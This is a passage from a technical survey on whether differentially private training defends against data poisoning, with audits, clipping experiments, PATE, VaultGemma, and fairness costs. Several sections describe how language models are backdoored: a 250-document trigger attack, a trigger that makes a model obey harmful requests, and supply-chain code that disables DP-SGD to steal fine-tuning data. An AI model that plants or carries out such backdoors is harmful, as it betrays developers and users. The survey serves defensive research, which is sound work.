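The wine test trained a private ridge regression model at ε = 1 on 1,598 red wines, with eleven measurements for each. The attacker chose a wine with the lowest quality score and tried to make the model give it the highest. Altering 100 wines, or 6.3 per cent of the data, reduced the attacker's cost substantially. At this ε, the bound is very weak even for 20 altered wines, because it allows the cost to fall by a factor of 485 million.

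Ma and colleagues also raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5 on the artificial data, with k fixed at 100. The attacker's cost moved closer to the bound, as expected if the noise had kept it high.

### Measuring ε with poisoned records

If a few poisoned records visibly change the models an algorithm produces, the algorithm's true ε can't be very small. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski and colleagues used this principle to measure a lower limit on the ε of DP-SGD.

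1. Copy a training set and replace k of its records with poisoned ones.
2. Train 500 models on each version, and use them to choose a test that tells the two kinds of model apart, such as whether the loss on the poisoned input is below a threshold.
3. Train another 500 models on each version and count how often the test gives the answer "poisoned".
4. From these counts, calculate a lower confidence limit p on the true rate for poisoned training, and an upper limit q on the rate for clean training.

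Ignoring δ, group privacy requires p ≤ e^(kε) · q, so

ε ≥ ln(p/q)/k.

For example, if four poisoned records give p = 60 per cent and q = 10 per cent, ε must be at least 0.45. Using more records makes the models easier to tell apart, but the lower bound on ε is divided by a larger k. Jagielski and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight records and reported the highest bound. With 500 models of each kind and 99 per cent confidence, even a perfect test can't establish an ε above 4.54 for one record, or above 0.57 for eight.

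They found that a standard backdoor attack measured privacy loss poorly. On Fashion-MNIST, it gave an estimated ε of at most 0.11 even when they clipped the gradients and added no noise, which makes the true ε infinite. The estimate was low because standard backdoors work by producing large gradients, and clipping shortens these.

"Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning" introduced an attack called ClipBKD. The attacker finds the direction in which the training inputs vary least, creates an input of ordinary length in that direction, and labels it with the class that a model considers least likely. The attacker then adds k copies of this record to the training data. Clean records push the model very little in this direction, so the effect of the poisoned records stands out even after clipping.

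The table shows the results for a small neural network that distinguished T-shirts from trousers. Each figure is the best from three clipping lengths.

| Proved ε | Measured, same starting parameters each time | Measured, usual random starting parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| Infinite (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.79 |

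With fixed starting parameters, the measured ε was between about a seventh and a quarter of the proved ε whenever noise was added. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that better mathematics could not reduce the proved ε by another factor of a thousand, as earlier improvements had. An attacker therefore does have at least some of the power that the guarantee allows.

The poison was harder to detect when training started from random parameters, and shorter clipping lengths then made it harder still. The measured ε depended more on the clipping length than on the amount of noise, although the proved ε depends only on the noise. The measured values are lower limits, which a better attack could raise. In the later audit by Pradhan and colleagues, replacing a record had a larger effect than the add-or-remove ε allows.

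Poisoning can also expose other people's data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) added eight poisoned images to CIFAR-10 to help an observer tell whether a particular image had been in the training set. The poison raised the share of training images the observer recognised from 7 to 59 per cent, while the share of other images wrongly flagged as training images was held at 0.1 per cent.

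As Tramèr and colleagues note, the privacy guarantee still holds when a dataset is poisoned. The observer is trying to detect a single honest record, so k is 1 however many other records are poisoned. At ε = 1, an observer with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent could recognise at most about 0.27 per cent of the images, plus δ.

### Poisoned gradients and clipping

Clipping or noise might hinder an attack even when the resulting ε is too large to give a useful guarantee. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* by choosing clipping and noise settings for their effect on poisoning, regardless of privacy.

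The researchers first compared the gradients of honest and poisoned records. In one test, they overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses and labelled the results "dress". The poisoned gradients were longer than the honest ones and pointed against them. In another test, they put a white square on 1 per cent of the training images and labelled them all "coat". The differences were large at first but faded during training, because the model could learn about the square without unlearning much else.

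Clipping should help if it shortens poisoned gradients more than clean ones. Hong and colleagues trained linear models to distinguish coats from dresses after adding randomly mislabelled images equal to 40 per cent of the clean data. The added images reduced accuracy by 2.8 per cent with ordinary training, but by only 1.1 per cent with clipped gradients. Adding noise as well brought no further benefit.

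Clipping failed against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by about 18 per cent and that of one of the clipped models by about 22 per cent. Its 4,320 poisoned records were 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 dress images of only two kinds. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and a developer who removed duplicates would probably notice it. But it shows how repetition can overcome clipping, since thousands of identical gradients add up even when each one is short.

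Other tests used a single, correctly labelled poisoned record to try to change the model's answer for one chosen input. The developer had already trained the model and was updating it on the poisoned data. For logistic regression on shopping records, clipping alone reduced the attack success rate from 47 to 9 per cent. Looser clipping combined with noise whose standard deviation was a hundredth of the clipping length gave about the same result. That is far too little noise for a meaningful ε, so the privacy guarantee can't explain the improvement, even though only one record was poisoned.

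When attackers could use several poisoned records, tighter clipping raised the average number they needed from 1.08 to 5.43, but the success rate stayed above 94 per cent at every clipping length tried. Larger amounts of noise stopped most of these attacks. At a noise level of 0.4, only 7 per cent succeeded, and those needed 27.5 records on average, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

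One experiment is particularly hard to explain by the privacy guarantee. Hong and colleagues first trained a model on clean data with clipping and very little noise, then updated it on poisoned data by ordinary training, without clipping or noise. Attacks using a single poisoned record succeeded 17 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent when both steps used ordinary training. No guarantee covered the update on poisoned data, so the earlier training must have left the model harder to attack.

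### The argument that differential privacy is not the defence

Oprea and Jagielski argue that the robustness of DP-SGD probably comes from clipping. To test this, they ran one experiment with a private algorithm that doesn't clip gradients and another with clipping but no noise.

They measured a defence in two ways. Its *vulnerability* compares the loss on the attacker's target with and without the defence:

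V = (loss with defence and poison − ordinary clean loss) / (ordinary poisoned loss − ordinary clean loss).

"Ordinary" here means a model trained without the defence. V is 0 if the defence restores the ordinary clean loss, 1 if it makes no difference, and more than 1 if it leaves the target worse off than no defence would. *Friendly fire* is the chance that the defence noticeably raises the loss on other inputs.

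The private algorithm was logistic regression with a random term in the loss, the method that Ma and colleagues had attacked. The attacker replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of the target. The table gives medians over 100 targets for handwritten 3s and 5s. Friendly fire here means an increase in loss of more than 0.1.

| ε | Accuracy | Median vulnerability | Median friendly fire |
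|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 | 37% |
| 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 | 19% |

Ordinary logistic regression was almost perfectly accurate. By these measures, private training was worse than no defence, and stronger privacy made it even worse. Results on artificial data followed the same pattern, with median vulnerabilities between 1.2 and 4.3.

V also counts damage that has nothing to do with poison. Suppose poison raises the ordinary model's loss on a target from 0.10 to 0.15, and the private model's loss from 0.50 to 0.52. The private model's loss rose by less than half as much, but V is 8.4 because the private model was already much worse on clean data. Oprea and Jagielski count this damage deliberately, since a wrong answer is equally wrong whether noise or poison caused it. V is therefore useful for deciding whether to adopt private training, but a high V doesn't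 show that poison has more effect on a private model.

The second experiment used ordinary gradient descent with clipping and no noise. At a clipping length of 0.2, the median vulnerability was 0.24, and accuracy fell only from 95.7 to 94.7 per cent. However, at this length clipping protected the target better than no defence in only 60 per cent of cases, and in about half at lengths of 0.1 and 0.4. At 0.05, the median vulnerability was 5.67. The test used only 20 targets and 25 training runs, so the differences between these settings are uncertain.

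The experiments show that a model with a privacy guarantee isn't necessarily safer than an ordinary one, and that clipping can help without any guarantee. They don't show that the noise in DP-SGD is useless, because neither experiment combined clipping with noise. Oprea and Jagielski cite a federated-learning study by Sun and colleagues in which adding noise gave more protection than clipping alone. They also cite Du and colleagues, who found that private training helped to detect backdoors in much larger models, and they suggest that neural networks may respond to private training differently from linear models.

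### Backdoors in hundreds of images

*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, by Razmi, Lou and Xiong, tested neural networks and reached a more favourable conclusion. The attacker added the BadNets patch and a wrong label to half the images in one class in most experiments, and to fewer in others. On CIFAR-10, the developer trained only the last layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Without a defence, the model was 91.2 per cent accurate, and the attack success rate was 98.1 per cent.

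The study compared DP-SGD with three other methods:

- In PATE, the developer splits the private data among many "teacher" models. The teachers vote on the labels of public images, and a "student" model learns from the noisy result. The developer can discard images on which too few teachers agree.
- LP-2ST protects only the labels, which it randomises. It trains in two stages and uses the first model to limit the choice of random labels to plausible ones.
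- ALIBI also protects only the labels. It adds Laplace noise to them and then estimates the true labels from the noisy ones during training.

Both label-private methods act on the link between the patch and the attacker's label, while leaving the images themselves unprotected.

Razmi and colleagues then poisoned 10 per cent of the images in the class and looked for the largest ε at which each method kept the attack success rate at 1 per cent or less.

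| Method | Accuracy | ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.7% | 2 | 140 seconds |
| PATE | 85.0% | Infinite (no noise) | 220 seconds |
| ALIBI | 89.5% | 2 (labels only) | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 (labels only) | 58 seconds |

With ε fixed at 1, DP-SGD and the two label-private methods stopped the attack almost completely when up to 10 per cent of the images were poisoned, while accuracy fell by about 10 points. Above 10 per cent, the attack success rate rose with the share of poisoned images, though accuracy hardly changed.

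This pattern is compatible with the bound of Ma and colleagues, as Razmi and colleagues say, but complete failure of the defence would have been compatible with it too. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so poisoning 10 per cent of a class means k = 500 poisoned images, and kε is 500 at ε = 1 and 1,000 at ε = 2. Even at ε = 1, the bound's factor of e^500 is about 10²¹⁷, which makes it vacuous for any realistic attack. Dong and colleagues' tighter formula for Gaussian noise gives no useful limit either. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 0.27, so 500 records can move the attacker's score by 135 standard deviations.

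The guarantee therefore can't explain why DP-SGD stopped these backdoors. Clipping is one possible explanation, but noise seems to matter too. With the clipping length fixed, adding more noise reduced both the attack success rate and accuracy, and with ordinary gradient descent the attack success rate fell faster than accuracy. Noise can make a rare pattern harder to learn even when there is no proof that the model can't learn it.

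The training curves support this explanation. Without noise, the loss on the backdoored images fell below the loss on clean images early in training. At ε = 1, the loss was lower on the clean images, so the model was learning the common patterns better than the patch. Razmi and colleagues suggest stopping training early, before the model fits the backdoored images.

At a high noise level, changing the clipping length affected the backdoor differently at a learning rate of 0.1 than at 0.01. Razmi and colleagues suspect that with a low learning rate, tight clipping and a lot of noise, the model barely learned the ordinary images but still learned the repetitive, striking patch. If so, settings that protect against one attack could help another, and a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't easily choose the right clipping length.

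### Why PATE works without noise

Razmi and colleagues found that PATE gave the best combination of accuracy and attack success rate when they removed its noise, and with it the privacy guarantee. The threshold for agreement among teachers mattered most, and raising it reduced the attack success rate with little loss of accuracy. With 200 teachers, the best CIFAR-10 setting required 180 to agree before an image went to the student.

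Without noise, PATE resembles DPA, which also trains separate models on separate parts of the data. But DPA's proof doesn't explain the result, because 200 parts give a certified radius of at most 99, and the teachers' data contained about 400 poisoned images even at the 10 per cent share.

A more likely explanation is that each teacher saw very few poisoned images. The private part of the data had 40,000 images, so each teacher received about 200, of which around two were poisoned. Two may be too few for a teacher to learn the patch, particularly when it also sees about 18 honest images from the same class. The student then learned from public images that the teachers, not the attacker, had labelled.

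PATE needed a fifth of the training data to be public, and training its 200 teacher models was slow. Adding enough noise for privacy also greatly reduced its accuracy.

### Tests on language models

In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested DP-SGD on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 67,349 training records from film reviews to judge whether the sentiment was positive. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some records and gave those records a chosen label. For comparison, they also tested ONION, a filter that uses a language model to detect and delete out-of-place words. The table shows the attack success rates, averaged over five runs.

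| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 67 | 99% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

The undefended model was about 96 per cent accurate. Private training reduced this to about 94 per cent at ε = 8 and to between 88 and 90 per cent at ε = 1. ONION reduced accuracy by about two points.

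Waheed and colleagues say that the results follow the group privacy bound, since the protection faded as the number of poisoned records grew. The bound does predict that trend, but the measured protection was much stronger than it guarantees. For an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time after clean training, the bound at ε = 1 guarantees nothing once there are five or more poisoned records, yet DP-SGD held the success rate to 2 per cent with 67 poisoned records.

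The choice of ε also made little difference. With 673 poisoned records, kε is 673 at ε = 1 and 5,384 at ε = 8, but the attack success rates differed by less than five percentage points. If the guarantee were responsible, one would expect a much larger difference. The results fit better with something both settings share, such as clipping, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test clipping without noise.

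ONION's results hardly changed with the amount of poison because it removed the trigger from every test input. The attacks still counted as successes were presumably ordinary mistakes by the model. But ONION depends on the trigger being an odd word, and a trigger made from a natural phrase would be harder to filter. DP-SGD doesn't have this limitation because it doesn't need to detect the trigger.

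Two other studies tested private fine-tuning against backdoors that steal training data. The attacker tampers with the model that a developer downloads, not with the fine-tuning data, so these aren't ordinary poisoning attacks. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested DP-SGD on Llama-3.1-8B with ε from 4 to 100. Without private training, its four scores for the success of data extraction were between 51 and 90. With DP-SGD, all four fell below 5, even at ε = 100, where the guarantee for a single record is practically empty.

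The model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 14 per cent to 1.2 per cent at ε = 4, and to 4.6 per cent at ε = 100. Such a model may leak little of its training data simply because it has learned little from them.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when an attacker tampers with the model's code. At ε = 4, DP-SGD reduced the attack success rate from over 98 per cent to zero, but it also removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning. The protection is also easy to bypass, because malicious code can detect DP-SGD and switch it off while the program runs.

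### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the successful defences were tested against poison that wasn't designed for private training. Razmi and colleagues used only the BadNets patch, and Waheed and colleagues only one trigger word.

Adapting an attack to the defence can make it much more effective. Against clipping without noise, ClipBKD made the poisoned and clean models perfectly distinguishable when the starting parameters were fixed, while the standard backdoor had little effect. A developer who had tested only the standard backdoor would have concluded that clipping was a strong defence. But ClipBKD changes how the model treats an artificial input in an unusual direction. Jagielski and colleagues didn't test whether the same idea could make a model misclassify natural images, which may be harder.

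An attacker can also use more records, choose ones whose gradients point the same way, or wait until the developer updates a trained model. Hong and colleagues found that poisoned and honest gradients differ more during an update, because the model already fits the honest data and so the honest gradients are small. Tight clipping reduces this advantage, but the gradients of several poisoned records can still add up. A trigger could also share features with honest images of the attacker's chosen class, so that the model learns it along with the common patterns. None of these experiments tested such a trigger against DP-SGD.

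In federated learning, an attacker may be able to avoid the defence by not running it. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studied a setting in which participants were supposed to run DP-SGD on their own data at ε = 1. When the server had no other defence, attackers who skipped this step had a success rate of nearly 100 per cent, much higher than those who ran it. But according to the study, attackers may also have a reason to add the noise, since it could disguise their poisoned updates from a server that looks for unusual ones.

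## The accuracy cost

Private training makes models less accurate even when nobody attacks, and the drop in accuracy grows with the number of poisoned records the guarantee must cover. Under group privacy, a developer who wants to keep kε at 1 can allow each record only ε = 1/k, so the noise must grow in proportion to k.

For the mean of n = 10,000 values between 0 and 1, the Laplace noise has scale 1/(nε). When ε = 1/k, the scale is k/n, so the noise grows in proportion to k.

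| Records covered | ε for each record | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

k/n is also the furthest that k people could move the true mean by changing their answers. Laplace noise with scale k/n moves the published mean by k/n on average, so every honest survey has a typical error as large as the worst shift the attackers could have caused.

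In return for the lost accuracy, attackers can no longer be certain of success. Suppose a town receives a grant if the published mean is above 0.5, and the honest mean is 0.45. Without noise, 1,000 people who raise the mean to 0.55 always win the grant. With noise of scale 0.1, they win it 70 per cent of the time, but the town also wins it 30 per cent of the time when everyone is honest. The attack therefore raises the town's chance of a grant by a factor of only 2.3, largely because the noise often causes the wrong decision even without an attack.

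### How clipping and noise reduce accuracy

In DP-SGD, both clipping and noise can reduce accuracy. Clipping removes information about how wrong the model is. Suppose a batch contains 99 records with gradients of length 0.5 pointing one way and one record with a gradient of length 50 pointing the other way. In ordinary training they almost cancel. With a clipping length of 1, the large gradient is cut to 1 against a total of 49.5 for the others, so it has little effect on the update. This is useful if the record is poisoned and harmful if it is a rare but genuine case. More training doesn't necessarily fix the problem, because the average of the clipped gradients may keep pointing in a different direction from the true average. A larger clipping length C removes less information but increases the noise.

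The size of the noise depends on the number of steps T and the number of records n. When σ is large, the whole training run is about as private as one Gaussian release with μ = q√T/σ, where q is the chance that a record enters a batch. The noise in each coordinate of the average gradient has standard deviation σC/(qn). Combining the two gives roughly

noise per coordinate = C√T/(nμ).

The developer needs μ = M/k to hold the total for k records at M. The noise is then (k/n) · C√T/M, which contains the same share k/n as the survey.

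For example, with 50,000 records, 2,000 steps, and μ = 0.27, which corresponds to ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise in each coordinate is about 0.0033C. Across a million parameters, this adds up to a noise vector of length 3.3C, while the average of the clipped gradients has length at most C. Training can still work because the noise from different steps partly cancels and the gradients tend to point in similar directions. Giving the same guarantee for ten records together would raise the length of the noise vector to 33C.

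Ten times as many records reduce the noise to a tenth for the same k. Larger batches also reduce the noise, even though the batch size doesn't appear in the formula. The formula holds only for large σ, and a developer with small batches has to use a small σ to keep the noise from swamping the gradients. For a given μ and number of steps, the noise is about 3.7 times the formula's value at σ = 0.5, 1.3 times at σ = 1, and 1.07 times at σ = 2. Enlarging the batches and raising σ therefore reduces the noise a lot at first and then hardly at all.

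Larger batches also need more computation. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models how the best use of computing power depends on the privacy budget and the amount of data. Scaling laws for ordinary models often assume unlimited data and no need for privacy.

Pretraining on public data also reduces the accuracy loss. The model has already learned general features, so the private stage may need fewer steps and can train fewer parameters. However, the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the public data.

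### Image classifiers in 2026

These methods have greatly improved private image classification on the standard tests. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) describes work by De and colleagues that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8 to 79.7 per cent. Among other changes, De and colleagues used larger batches, averaged the model's parameters over time, and trained on several altered copies of each image. With pretraining on ImageNet, a private model reaches 94.7 per cent at ε = 1.

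Mokhtari and colleagues tested whether this progress carries over to medical images, where privacy matters more. They used chest X-rays, labelled with up to five conditions, and photographs of retinas, graded for damage from diabetes. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to one without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent. The table shows results for one type of network, a Wide-ResNet.

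| Images and starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, from scratch | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| X-rays, pretrained on ImageNet | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| Retinas, from scratch | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Retinas, pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

Pretraining raised the private scores for retinas by 14 points at ε = 1 and 23 points at ε = 8, but raised the scores for X-rays by only 2 and 4 points. Mokhtari and colleagues found more generally that public data helped more at larger ε. Defence against poisoning needs a small ε, so public data will probably help less there. At ε = 1, a network with fixed, hand-designed filters and no public data scored 78.2 on the X-rays, about the same as the pretrained Wide-ResNet.

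The techniques that had worked on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results. Increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 improved most of the X-ray models but not the retina models. The retina dataset is about a sixth the size of the X-ray dataset, and the number of passes over the data was fixed, so larger batches left too few training steps. Training on altered copies of the images also generally helped the X-ray models but not the retina models.

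Mokhtari and colleagues cite better results for the X-rays from private models that were pretrained on a larger public collection. These models score 86.3 at ε = 1 and 89.2 at ε = 8, while the best model without privacy scores 93.7.

Even the strictest of these settings offers little protection against poisoning. The X-ray dataset has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient, so a guarantee covering all the images of ten patients needs k to be about 35. Keeping kε at 1 would require an ε of about 0.03, far below the smallest value in the benchmark.

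At the extreme of ε = 0, the model learns nothing from the private images, so nobody can poison it through them. Mokhtari and colleagues tested this too, using large public models that match images to text descriptions. The best scored 59.1 on the X-rays, and 50.7 on the retinas, which is close to guessing.

### VaultGemma

Language models lose more accuracy when all of their training is private. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, October 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, which was then the largest openly released language model trained privately from the start. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and σ = 0.61.

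The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an ordinary model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. ARC-E consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
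| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have causes other than private training, since VaultGemma used the training data and much of the design of the older Gemma 2.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that private models also make more false statements. They asked models to write encyclopaedia articles, split the articles into individual claims, and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 and 39.1 per cent for GPT-2. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2,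 51.9 and 27.7 per cent. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data as VaultGemma but has more parameters, scored about 50 per cent on both, so the choice of data can't explain VaultGemma's lower accuracy.

The loss was smaller when only fine-tuning was private. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 articles that were new to it. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9 to 37.7 per cent. With private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. Private fine-tuning therefore lost most or all of the benefit, but it did not seem to damage what the model already knew. People who checked a sample of the claims also found more unsupported ones from the private model at ε = 16, though they often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual claims.

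Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, to test how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. Without differential privacy, the pretrained model could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With differential privacy at ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. A false fact planted by an attacker would presumably be just as hard for the model to learn. But the required number of repetitions also depends on the size of the training set, because a larger set needs less noise for the same guarantee.

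### The 250-document attack

The guarantee's value against poisoning depends on how many records a real attack needs. For language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this number may be small and fairly constant. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a few hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

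The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

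None of this training was differentially private. If someone used the same 250 documents against a model with VaultGemma's guarantee, and each document counted as one record, kε would be 500 and the bound would allow the attack's chance of success to grow by a factor of about 10²¹⁷. For an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time after clean training, the bound at k = 250 is useful only if ε is below 0.018. Keeping kε at 1 requires ε = 0.004, which is 1/500 of VaultGemma's.

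The true number of records would be higher, because VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a whole document. The poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so each would span about 2.6 sequences on average if the text were split at random points, giving k = 660 and kε = 1,320. Google's data preparation could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts repeated sequences separately.

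However, ε = 2 makes VaultGemma look more sensitive to poisoning than it probably is. Its 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and training samples each one about four times. Treating the whole run as one Gaussian release gives a rough μ of 0.05 for a single sequence. One planted sequence could then raise an attack's chance of success from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, while ε = 2 allows 7.4 per cent. The published ε is much larger than μ because it has to hold except with a probability of about one in ten billion.

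By the same estimate, 50 planted sequences could raise the 1 per cent chance to about 50 per cent. With 660, the total μ is about 31 and the bound gives no useful limit. Reducing the total to 1 would limit the chance to 9 per cent, but would take about 14 times as much noise at the same number of steps and batch size. Nobody has published how accurate such a model would be, but VaultGemma is already much less accurate than ordinary models.

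The comparison leaves out the possibility that an attacker would need more than 250 documents to backdoor a private model. Clipping and noise have stopped other backdoors that the guarantee didn't cover, and they could hinder this one too.

If the number of poisoned documents really does stay constant, larger training sets make the attack easier to mount but could also reduce the accuracy lost to protection, because the noise depends on k/n. The largest model of Souly and colleagues has about 22 times as many parameters as their smallest and was trained on about 22 times as much data. For the same number of steps and the same k, the noise in each coordinate is 1/22 as large. The larger model has more coordinates, but the total length of the noise still falls to about a fifth.

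### Small groups lose more

Differential privacy reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. In the survey of 10,000 people, protecting against ten poisoned records adds noise of scale 0.001 to the overall mean. For the mean of a group of 100 people, the same protection requires noise of scale 0.1.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that neural networks have a similar problem. They cut the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500, trained networks on the set, and compared accuracy on the 8s with accuracy on the 2s, which were still plentiful.

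| Training method | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

Clipping without noise gave 93 per cent accuracy on the 8s, and so did noise without clipping, so most of the lost accuracy came from combining the two. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s. The model often got them wrong, so their gradients were long, and without clipping they outweighed the noise. After clipping to length 1, the 8s in a batch could contribute at most about 2.3 to the summed gradient, compared with about 28 for a common digit, while the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.8. The gradients for the 8s remained long throughout training, which shows that the model never learned to fit them, and training for longer didn't close the gap.

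Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov kept σ the same. With only 50 images of the digit 8, the model couldn't learn it at all when ε was below 10.

They saw the same tendency on more realistic data. A model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. A model that judged the sentiment of tweets lost more on those in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 tweets. In general, accuracy fell most for the groups that ordinary models already did worst on. But group size didn't fully explain the losses. In a set of nature photographs, the private model still classified reptiles well, although they were relatively rare.

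### Why some loss is unavoidable

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, proved that better algorithms can't always remove this inequality. Their proof uses data with a few common groups and very many rare ones, where one group's label gives no information about another's. A private learner must then often be wrong about any group that appears fewer than about ln 2/ε times, provided δ is small enough. At ε = 0.1, this means groups with fewer than six records. With two equally likely labels, the learner gets such a group wrong more than a sixth of the time. The flipped-label argument gives a stronger bound here, an error of at least a sixth for groups of up to 16 records, but the result of Sanyal and colleagues also covers a positive δ and more than two labels.

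Their first theorem shows that a developer who measures only overall accuracy could miss the problem. It concerns private learners with ε below 1.11 that make no mistakes on groups seen more than once. On some datasets, such a learner has an overall error below 2.5 per cent, but its error on the rare groups is at least 50 percentage points higher.

Reducing ε further can eventually narrow the accuracy gap between common and rare groups, but only because the model starts to fail on the common ones too. On CIFAR-10, Sanyal and colleagues found that stronger privacy widened the gap while the model was accurate overall, and narrowed it once ε was so small that the model was inaccurate on nearly everything.

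The theory assumes that data from one group teaches the model nothing about the others, but real groups often overlap. Sanyal and colleagues divided a set of celebrity photographs into small groups by eleven attributes, such as hair colour, and found that private training reduced accuracy more for the rare groups. They found no such effect when they used eleven other attributes, which produced groups of similar sizes. A group's size may matter less than how well the rest of the data fits it, as with the poisoning attacks of Rose and colleagues.

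### Remedies and their effect on poisoning

Most of the proposed remedies change how the algorithm clips gradients. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) was an early attempt to prevent unequal losses of accuracy. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) describes several others. DP-SGD-Fair sets each group's clipping length based on the group's size and adjusts the noise to match. A method by Esipova and colleagues adapts the clipping length during training. The 2025 paper adds a lower limit to the adaptive length, which stops the algorithm from clipping ever more severely.

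*SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) replaces the sharp cut-off in ordinary clipping with a smooth curve. Ordinary clipping gives gradients of length 2 and 20 the same length, whereas the smooth version limits both but keeps the second longer. On hospital records and census data, it reduced the differences between groups by up to 87 per cent compared with DP-SGD, although a difference can shrink without the worse-off group gaining accuracy.

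These remedies could also help a poisoner. Suppose a developer raises the clipping length for a small group from 1 to 4. An attacker who can plant records that appear to belong to the group can then push the model four times as far with each one. To keep the same ε, the developer has to add four times as much noise, which makes the model less accurate for everyone else. Smooth clipping keeps the limit the same but restores some influence to records with unusually long gradients, which the poisoned records of Hong and colleagues often had. An algorithm can't use gradient length alone to distinguish a rare patient's record from an attacker's.

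Small groups therefore lose the most accuracy to private training, and an attacker needs few records to outnumber their honest ones. More noise can lower both accuracy and the attack success rate, as *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* found for backdoors, but the lost accuracy can be most of what an attacker targeting a small group wanted.

The lost accuracy also weakens the guarantee. If a private model with ε = 0.1 misread 3 per cent of the 8s without poison, the bound would stay below 1 for up to 35 poisoned records. If it misread 23 per cent, as the private model of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did at a much larger ε, the bound would stay below 1 for only up to 14 poisoned records.
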